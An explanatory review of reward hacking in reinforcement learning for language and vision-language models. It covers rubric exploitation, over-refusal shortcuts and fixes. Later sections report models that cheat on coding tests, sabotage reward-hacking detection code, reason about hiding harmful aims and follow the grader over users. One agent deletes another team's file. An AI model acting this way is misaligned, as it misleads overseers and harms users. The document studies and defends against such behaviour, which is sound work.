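The second policy had started by writing its own answers and learning to match the larger model's token probabilities at each point, whereas the first had copied finished answers. The search flagged only 1.7% of the second policy's answers, and re-marking lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The difference probably arose because the first policy picked up claims of compliance from the answers it copied and reinforcement learning then amplified them.

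Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't solve the problem. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy learned to write outlines. For example, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without giving one. Re-marking lowered this policy's score from 0.677 to 0.362.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Accurate judging doesn't help with faults that no criterion in the rubric covers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

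The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

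The comparison without the rubric somewhat favours the starting model, because its instructions included a conciseness score and a warning against long lists with errors. However, all three panel members also found that factual correctness fell. HealthBench is itself a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion, so a rise in the HealthBench scores above doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

### The self-internalisation gap

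Running three frontier models at every check is expensive. The researchers therefore developed a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have the policy write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

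If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it. Answers written with the rubric are a good target because the panel scored them highly throughout training. In the medical run with the weak judge, they averaged 0.81, while the policy's ordinary answers never passed 0.38.

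In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. Across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the weak judge's peak.

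The gap can't measure what the rubric leaves out, because its target is an answer written to satisfy the rubric. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though graders who didn't use the rubric preferred the starting model.

### Stronger judges and quoted evidence

Replacing the weak judge with the strong one cut the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, on the seven-point scale. A stronger judge doesn't have to be very large. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, almost as often as the 120-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%, because it gave undeserved credit on 37.1% of criteria. Developers should measure how often a judge gives undeserved credit before training, instead of relying on its size.

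Another remedy is to make the judge quote the passage that earns each credit and have a program confirm that the passage is in the answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this when they re-marked the flagged answers. Telling the judge to ignore bare claims and quote evidence lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and the program's check of the quotes lowered it further to 0.404. Most of the drop came from the instructions, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of requiring quotes from the effect of the warning about claims. The researchers used this method only to re-mark answers, so a policy trained against it might still find a way around it.

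A missing or inaccurate quote may be the judge's mistake. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading for legal answers, recommends running the judge again or asking a person, and never deducting marks for an invalid quote. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixes the checklist before grading and varies the evidence rule with the type of criterion. The rule has to vary because no single quote can show that an answer is concise or free of errors. A quote also shows only that the answer contains a statement, not that the statement is true. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses evidence in training by making credit depend on how fully an answer covers and supports the required content.

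### Rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make the rubric less predictable. At each training step, a program removes a random share of the criteria, keeping at least three, and scores the answer on the rest:

reward = weight of kept criteria that the answer meets ÷ total weight of kept criteria

The method uses the same criteria for all answers to a prompt at a given step, so GRPO can still compare them. If a policy opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized", dropping half the criteria lets the summary earn credit only about half the time. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

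The researchers trained Qwen3 policies against GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, scored the policies on prompts from outside the training data. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Field and method | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
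| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak, and it doesn't replace early stopping. In science, the best checkpoint from the run without dropout scored ten points higher than the late average with dropout.

The medical gains are also uncertain. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the first dropout run averaged 26.2%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, but a repeat run averaged 23.1%. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best in most settings. In medicine, removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

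Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a unit. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though the 2.8-point gain is relative to the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter runs.

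### Protocol-level rubrics

Dropout still adds up separate criteria, so minor merits can make up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this addition is the main problem in medical advice. Its method sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A language model rewrites each group as a short description with a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail that stage whatever else it contains:

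reward = weight of groups passed ÷ total weight of all groups

An answer passes a group only if it meets all the group's criteria and doesn't trigger the failure clause. In the warfarin rubric, an incomplete but safe answer and one that told the patient to stop taking the drug both scored 0.71 under the plain formula. Suppose one group, worth 5 points, contains the bleeding warning and the rule against stopping warfarin, and another, worth 2, contains the referral and the safer painkiller. The safe answer still scores 5/7, or 0.71, but the dangerous one drops to 2/7, or 0.29.

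The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
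| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Every change to how the criteria were combined helped, while shorter answers and heavier weights barely made a difference. In medicine, a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10 did as well as the protocol-level rubric and required no rewriting. In science, the protocol-level rubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

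None of these rewards restored the starting model's appropriateness. They still add up credit across groups, so a policy can still gain by adding material. Two judges who used no rubric disagreed about whether the medical policy trained with protocol-level rubrics was better than the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers raised appropriateness to 66.3, but lowered the score on a science test from 41.1 to 36.0.

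The paper also describes a useful check to run before training. The researchers edited the starting model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on such a reward will probably teach the policy to name more items and neglect the decision.

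### A monitoring routine

Developers can fix some faults before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics at that stage, and the editing test above shows which shortcuts a rubric would reward. Developers should also set aside about 300 prompts, save the starting model's answers to them, and choose reference judges from other model families. During training, they should then:

1. **At every step,** log the training score, the score for each group of criteria, answer length, and the share of prompts on which all answers score the same. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes runs in which the total score rises while the scores for different parts of the rubric diverge.
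2. **Every 20 to 25 steps,** have a reference judge re-mark answers to the reserved prompts, and calculate the exploitation rate and the self-internalisation gap. The first 50 steps need closer checks, because in a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in that time.
3. **At the same checks,** compare the highest-scoring answers with earlier ones and count new stock phrases, claims of compliance and outlines. Wang, Hao and colleagues used thresholds of 15% to 30% of high-scoring answers to date the start of exploitation, so 15% is a reasonable point at which to investigate.
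4. **Every 50 to 100 steps,** have graders without the rubric compare the policy's answers with the starting model's in both orders, and have a person with knowledge of the subject read a sample.

A reasonable rule is to stop training when the reference score has stayed below its best for about 100 steps while the training score has kept rising, and to return to the checkpoint with the best reference score. The case for stopping is stronger if the self-internalisation gap has also peaked. A single drop in the reference score isn't enough reason to stop, because it may be temporary. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score dipped from 0.379 at step 250 to 0.369 at step 300, recovered by step 350 and then fell to 0.360 by step 450.

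If graders who don't see the rubric start to prefer the starting model's answers, developers should stop training sooner, even if the reference judge's rubric score is still rising. They then need to revise the criteria or how the reward combines them, because further training on the same rubric would probably make the answers worse.

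## Rewarding vision-language models for what the image shows

Many rewards for answers about images check only the text. They compare the final answer with a known one, look for a refusal, or search for certain words. A policy can pass such checks without using the image, by refusing, guessing from the question, or describing things that aren't there. This can happen even without a learned reward model that has its own text shortcuts.

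### Refusing, guessing and inventing evidence

A model can give the same stock refusal to any image, and its refusal may be unrelated to what the image shows. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to harmless and harmful requests. This clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of 22 model settings. In ten of them the model became stricter and refused many more harmless requests, and in seven it became looser and refused fewer harmful ones. Developers should therefore include blank images when they test for over-refusal.

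Guessing is harder to notice because it can raise benchmark scores. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL policy on geometry problems, then repeated the training with a grey rectangle in place of every image. Accuracy on tests with real images rose from 17.5% to 41.3% after normal training and to 30.0% after training on grey rectangles, so about half of the gain didn't depend on seeing the training images. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that share was 78%. The policies trained on grey rectangles lost almost all of their gain when tested without images. Removing images at test time therefore shows whether a policy uses them, but not whether training taught it to use them better.

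Long training on real images can make a policy worse at reading them. In two runs of 400 steps, accuracy on the geometry test rose to about 44%, but accuracy on a separate test of reading coordinates from plots fell from 45.5% before training to about 41%. Each item in the plot test pairs one question with two plots that differ in one fact. The policy gets credit only if it answers correctly for both plots, so a policy that ignores the plots scores zero.

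Invented evidence can earn reward from both a simple program and a model judge. In *VIG-RL* (2026), a policy had to find relevant images and place them in its answers. When trained only on a vision-language judge's score, it wrote fluent text around image identifiers that didn't exist. Its text scored 80.5, but it scored zero for choosing the right images. The researchers fixed this by having the judge score the text and a program check the images. Policies can also exploit programs. Wang and colleagues describe policies that draw a box around the whole image to inflate their hit rate on object-finding tasks. A penalty on box size can discourage this.

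### Three rewards for one safety task

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on one task. Each prompt pairs an image with a question, and the policy should answer harmless prompts and refuse risky ones. A language model labelled prompts from public safety benchmarks as benign, risky or ambiguous, and wrote a reference answer for each prompt. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, then trained them with GRPO.

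The outcome-only reward depends mainly on the risk label and on whether the answer contains a refusal phrase:

| Prompt | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The policy doesn't receive the label. If it can't tell whether a prompt is risky or benign, refusing gets a higher reward on average whenever the prompt has more than a one in three chance of being risky. On ambiguous prompts, refusing always gets a higher reward. The reward also doesn't depend on what an answer says, apart from small adjustments for length and repetition.

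The answer-aware reward compares the wording with the reference answer:

reward = 0.5 × points for refusing or answering + 3 × √(share of the reference answer's words that appear in the policy's answer)

An answer containing a quarter of the reference's words gets 1.5 points from the second term. The team also changed the points in the first term, so refusing an ambiguous prompt now loses 0.2 points and answering one gains 0.5.

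The evidence-aware reward adds a check against a list of things in the image, which a vision-language model prepared in advance:

added reward = 0.75 × √(share of listed items mentioned) − 1.6 × share of content words found in neither the list nor the reference

Mentioning a quarter of the listed items earns 0.375 points, whether or not the answer says anything true about them.

A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model served as the reference grader. It read the image, the question, the risk label and the reference answer, and classed an output as hacking if, for example, it refused needlessly or ignored the question. Yao and colleagues report two rates:

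reward hacking rate = outputs classed as hacking ÷ all outputs

newly rewarded failure rate = hacking outputs that score higher than the fine-tuned starting model's answer ÷ all outputs that score higher

Suppose 40 of 100 outputs involve hacking, and 60 of the 100 score higher than the starting model's answers. If 30 of those 60 involve hacking, the first rate, over all outputs, is 40%, and the second, over the higher-scoring outputs, is 50%. A higher second rate means hacking is more common where the training reward went up. The second rate was higher under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware rewards, at 2 and 32 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning was creating failures. But the second rate is calculated without checking whether the starting model's answer was already bad, so it can include some failures that the policy inherited.

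The table gives the reward hacking rate on clean data, which contains only benign and risky prompts.

| Policy size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger policies and the answer-aware reward each reduced hacking, but neither removed it. Under the outcome-only reward, the grader still scored 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter policy's answers below the starting model's. Under the answer-aware reward, the average answer improved slightly at every size, but 26.4% of the largest policy's answers got worse.

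Hacking was more common when the team added ambiguous prompts to the training and test data. At 2 billion parameters, the rate rose to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward, 30.6% under the answer-aware reward and 36.7% under the evidence-aware reward. At 32 billion parameters, the answer-aware rate rose to 15.8%. Yao and colleagues blame the reward's design rather than the difficulty of the prompts. Their explanation fits the outcome-only reward, which favours refusing every ambiguous prompt. But the answer-aware reward favours answering them, and its rate rose by almost as much at 2 billion parameters (5.1 points against 5.5), so difficulty probably matters too.

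The best response to an ambiguous prompt may be a safe completion. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of over-refusal on images, counts safe completions separately from direct answers and refusals. A reward based only on detecting refusal phrases can't distinguish all three.

These rates depend on the judgement of a grader model from the same family as the policies. The clean test set has only 320 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of about two to three points.

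### Checking visual evidence with keywords or a judge

Adding the keyword check raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 points compared with the answer-aware reward. Any one of these increases could be due to chance, but the rate rose at all four sizes, probably because a policy can get the extra reward by naming objects without using them to answer the question.

The team tested a better verifier on questions about charts. A vision-language judge received the chart and the answer. The reward rose by 1 for a grounded answer and by 0.25 for a partly grounded one, and fell by 1 for an ungrounded one. The team instructed the judge to treat a stock refusal that lists objects from the image as ungrounded. Adding this judge to the answer-aware reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

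Yao and colleagues conclude that extra visual information helps only when the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but they tested the keyword verifier on safety questions and the judge on charts, so the task may explain part of the difference in results. The judge was also the same model as the reference grader, which may exaggerate the improvement. Running both verifiers on both tasks, with a reference grader from another model family, would show whether the verifier's reliability explains the difference.

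### Algorithms under an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues also compared training algorithms in a stress test with an unrealistic reward. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a penalty for long answers. Neither the image nor the risk label affected the score, so the best policy was to refuse everything.

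GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% at the three sizes tested, from 2 to 8 billion parameters. RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, had rates of 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a different clipping rule, fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion. The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward is unreliable, but in the 2-billion-parameter runs it was also the slowest to raise the reward. Slow learning, an advantage with a reward this bad, is a drawback with a good one, so the test is little help in choosing an algorithm for an ordinary reward.

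### How video shortcuts form and reverse

In video, a policy can look at the frames and still ignore their order. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL policy on video questions and penalised correct answers that stayed the same after a program shuffled the frames:

reward = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × right format − λ × (1 if the answer is correct and unchanged by shuffling, otherwise 0)

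Xu tested the policies on 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events. Even early in training, shuffling left about 75% to 78% of answers unchanged. Without a penalty, that share rose sharply between roughly steps 16 and 24 and levelled off at 91%. A second run with a different random seed followed nearly the same curve. At λ = 1, the policy first learned the shortcut, with the share peaking at about 89%, and then partly lost it. At λ = 2, the share fell earlier but fluctuated more.

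The table shows the levels that the policies settled at. The last column is the overall accuracy minus the share of answers that were both correct and unchanged.

| λ | Unchanged by shuffling | Correct | Correct and changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 17% |

Correct answers that depended on frame order became about four times as common, but overall accuracy fell by 27 points. Xu interprets the lost accuracy as mostly guesswork, but the reward formula suggests another cause. At λ = 1, a correct answer that survives shuffling earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The reward therefore favors wrong answers on questions that a single frame can settle. At λ = 0.5, the correct answer would earn 0.5, more than the wrong one. Developers could also apply the penalty only to questions that depend on order.

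The shortcut was also easier to prevent than to remove, at least in this one model and with this one kind of disturbance. Xu took checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps at λ = 1. Starting from a checkpoint before the jump brought the share of unchanged answers down to 60%, while starting after the shortcut was established left it between 78% and 88%.

### Rewarding a description of the image

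Another approach rewards the policy for writing down what it sees. In Li, Yu and colleagues' *Vision-SR1* (2025), the policy describes the image, reasons and answers. The same model then answers the question again using the description instead of the image, and the description earns a reward if this second answer is correct. The training program calculates separate advantages for the two passes, so a good description can get credit even when the first answer is wrong.

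With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL policy, the method averaged 52.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 50.7 for training on final answers alone. Twenty training steps took about 13 hours instead of 10.5. The share of cases with a correct answer but an inadequate description, which the method was meant to reduce, fell only slightly, from 10.1% to 9.8% with this policy and from 10.4% to 9.4% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

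One weakness is that the policy can write the answer into the description. *Seeing with You* (2026) has a language model look for this and gives such descriptions no reward:

description reward = (1 − leak) × share of correct answers reached with the help of the description

Here leak is 1 if the description gives away the answer and 0 otherwise. *See First, Answer Later* (2026) also checks for leaks before a reader without the image tries to answer the question. The reader may still guess correctly from the question alone, which rewards a useless description. Developers can find questions that allow this by giving the reader no description.

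### Visual rubrics

A rubric can reward a model for getting individual facts about an image right. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to write criteria for about 50,000 image questions, roughly seven per question. Some criteria cover what the image shows, and others the reasoning or the user's instructions. The reward combines the criteria met with the correctness of the final answer, and an answer that makes a listed mistake loses both kinds of credit. When the judge can identify the sentence its verdict is based on, the credit for that criterion goes only to the text up to the end of that sentence.

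On four general and academic benchmarks, the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model averaged 67.63. Fine-tuning lowered this to 64.93, and training with the full method then raised it to 68.04, so much of the improvement recovered earlier losses. Rewarding only the final answer gave 66.25, while using the rubric without assigning credit to parts of the answer gave 67.74. Most of the full method's advantage over the final-answer reward therefore came from the rubric. On seven maths, chart and logic benchmarks, the full method raised the original model's average from 58.56 to 62.45, but rewarding only the final answer reached 61.94.

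The judge in this training reads each criterion and the policy's answer but not the image. It can check the answer against a criterion such as "the chart shows 40 sales in May", but it can't detect that the criterion is wrong or that the answer also mentions a bar that doesn't exist.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* gives the judge the image as well, and uses rubrics to choose preference pairs for DPO. Across three benchmarks, the starting model averaged 81.14. Training on pairs chosen by rubric raised the average to 82.69, while training on pairs chosen by the final result lowered it to 75.82.

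Giving the judge the image still doesn't show whether the image caused the answer. *Evidence-RL* (2026) tests this more directly by altering the policy's internal representations of the relevant region and of comparable regions. It rewards answers whose probability depends more on the relevant region. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) trains the policy to attend to regions marked in advance, but only on answers that already receive a high reward. This raised average scores by 2.5 to 3.1 points over DAPO.

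### Perception checks as gates

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents PEARL, a method that uses a checklist of questions to test whether the policy can read the image before training it on the main question. If the main question is how much sales rose between two months on a bar chart, the policy might first have to give the value of each bar. GPT-4.1 wrote the checklists, and a program marks the answers.

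The policy answers the checklist five times. If every answer is wrong, the program skips the main question at that step. Otherwise, it scales the advantages on the main question:

new advantage = old advantage × min(average checklist score, 0.5)

An average of 0.2 multiplies the advantage by 0.2, while averages of 0.5 and 1.0 both multiply it by 0.5. The gate is loose because a single correct checklist answer opens it. The checklist also trains the policy directly through a second objective with a weight of 0.1.

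With a 7-billion-parameter policy, ordinary GRPO averaged 44.2 on six maths and logic benchmarks. Adding the checklist reward raised the average to 45.8, and changing the data filter and removing the KL penalty raised it to 46.7. The gate and the scaling raised it to 47.9, about a third of the total gain. A longer checklist based on a full description of the image didn't help. It averaged 45.5, probably because many of its questions had little to do with the problem.

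PEARL also helped a stronger model, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's average from 62.0 to 63.5, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 61.1. In the same paper, Vision-SR1 scored 42.1 at 7 billion parameters, below ordinary GRPO, though it beat GRPO at 3 billion. Rewarding correct answers to short, checkable factual questions seems more dependable than rewarding free descriptions. It doesn't guarantee grounded reasoning, because the policy answers the checklist separately and could still answer the main question without using those visual facts.

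### Questions that can't be answered without looking

Developers can also keep the same reward and change the questions. Ye and colleagues generated plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They paired each plot with another that had the same question but one changed fact, so the text gave no clue to the answer. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format.

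After 100 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% on new plots with more points than any in training. Training on grey rectangles instead of plots produced almost none of this gain. Adding a caption that contained the answer to each training prompt cut the gain after 30 steps from 32 percentage points to 12, although the policy earned nearly full reward with or without the caption. Captions can help a reward model check an answer, but including them in the policy's prompt can let the policy earn reward without using the image.

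Training only on such plots lowered accuracy on ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. When the plots made up a third of the training data, accuracy on ordinary questions was 51.9%, and the policy kept more than 80% of the gain on plots. Ye and colleagues haven't tested the approach on photographs, where it is much harder to be sure that a question can't be answered from the text alone.

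## Checking what a flawed reward teaches beyond the task

Reward hacking can do harm on the kind of task a model trained on, as when a policy pads its medical answers, but it can also change how the model behaves on tasks that the reward never scored. Wang and colleagues' survey describes models that learned from low-stakes examples of reward hacking, then exploited new rewards in unfamiliar settings and sometimes misbehaved in broader ways. It also describes a curriculum of flawed rewards that led to reward tampering, where a model interferes with the scoring process.

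### From cheating on code tests to sabotage

The best-known evidence comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on something much narrower. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning on synthetic documents (texts that a language model writes for this purpose). They then ran reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones that could be exploited. One exploit made a program exit with a success code before any test could fail.

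When the model learned to cheat, its results on tests of misalignment got worse at about the same time, although nothing in training rewarded the misaligned behaviours those tests measure. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful aims behind an acceptable answer. When it worked on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious actors in test scenarios.

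Ordinary safety training with chat prompts fixed the model's behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and takes many steps. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a line to the training prompt saying that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, plausibly because a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to act against its instructions.

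Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the main effect in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs per setting. Inoculation prompting and environments without the exploit both reduced misalignment. Jose and Stastny also used synthetic documents to try to teach the model that reward hacking was acceptable. Behavioural tests suggested that it had absorbed the idea, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. Teaching a model this belief through documents therefore can't simply replace a line in the training prompt that permits hacking.

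Inoculation prompting may also leave problems that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide misalignment, so that it appears only in response to certain kinds of prompt.

### Measuring whether a model follows the grader

A model may behave well because it follows its developers' intentions or because good behaviour scores well. Its answers look the same in both cases as long as the grader (the automated process that scores them) rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs. Their method has three steps:

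1. A language model writes about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one behaviour, and about as many in which users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

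The opposing preference is necessary because a model that learns only that the grader rewards a certain coding style might infer that users like it too. The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = log-odds of the behaviour when the grader rewards it − log-odds when the grader rewards the opposite

The log-odds of a rate p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Using them keeps the measure useful when a behaviour is already very common or very rare. The team checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

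The team then tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader on neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Their preferences between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise, with the gaps calculated from the published rates.

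| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say it rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the clearest evidence of reward-seeking is the fall to 9% after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. None of these rates applies to the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

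This increase shows up mainly in what the models did. It would have been harder to see in their reasoning, because the two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% and 32% of transcripts on the team's reward-seeking tests.

Training a model to cheat had a larger effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before such training and 86 afterwards. Højmark and colleagues did not train the cheating version themselves, so it is a fairer test of their method.

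### Character training under a bad reward

Developers might hope to prevent this by teaching a model firm principles before reinforcement learning. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the idea on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family. Each of their three constitutions contained the same five rules, which told the model to refuse help with serious harm, tell the truth, complete tasks without gaming the way they are scored, favour America and prefer certain cheeses to others. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so they showed whether the training had worked. The constitutions differed in the reasons they gave:

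- **Bare rules** gave no reason.
- **Assigned rules** said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them.
- **Value-grounded rules** derived the other four from loyalty to America. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

The model learned its constitution from synthetic documents, then from example answers, and finally from 60 steps of GRPO. In that last stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each answer against the constitution's rules. Further reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for breaking those rules.

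In one experiment, a helpfulness judge rewarded full answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, while the model lost reward for answering the same requests in plain form. The original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to new maths-style requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models reached 60% by then and roughly caught up by step 120. When the constitution judge replaced the helpfulness judge on some of the other prompts, the character-trained models still reached 65%. Rates for the three constitutions overlapped, and character training without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so neither the reasons in the constitutions nor that rule explains the delay.

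Character training did change how the models justified their answers. In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the original model. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't bring back their refusals.

The other experiment used coding environments that the model could exploit, and left out the bare-rules model. The researchers measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution can't pass. On one set, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, even when constitution questions made up about a quarter of each training step. Those questions were single-turn conversations, and their lessons about gaming metrics didn't carry over to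 coding.

The principles lasted better on tasks unlike those in training. On short text tasks with an exploitable scoring rule, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. But on one of the two coding tests, all three monitoring models detected a smaller share of the character-trained models' exploits, apparently because those exploits occurred on tasks where cheating is harder to recognise.

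Neither experiment produced the severe, general misalignment that Anthropic had reported, although harmful actions in agentic tests became somewhat more common. The result may depend on the starting model, the environments and what the model already knows about cheating. Khursheed and colleagues studied one 20-billion-parameter model, trained it once with each constitution and made every coding environment exploitable. Their results show that a strong opposing reward can overcome character training, but they don't show how often ordinary training does so.

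### Current cheating rates

Recent models appear to cheat less, at least on one independent test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and covers 20 models. The figures below for Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and the two GPT models come from the tracker's page, and the others come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

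| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but even the upper end is below the estimate for Opus 5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal reports that the company funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

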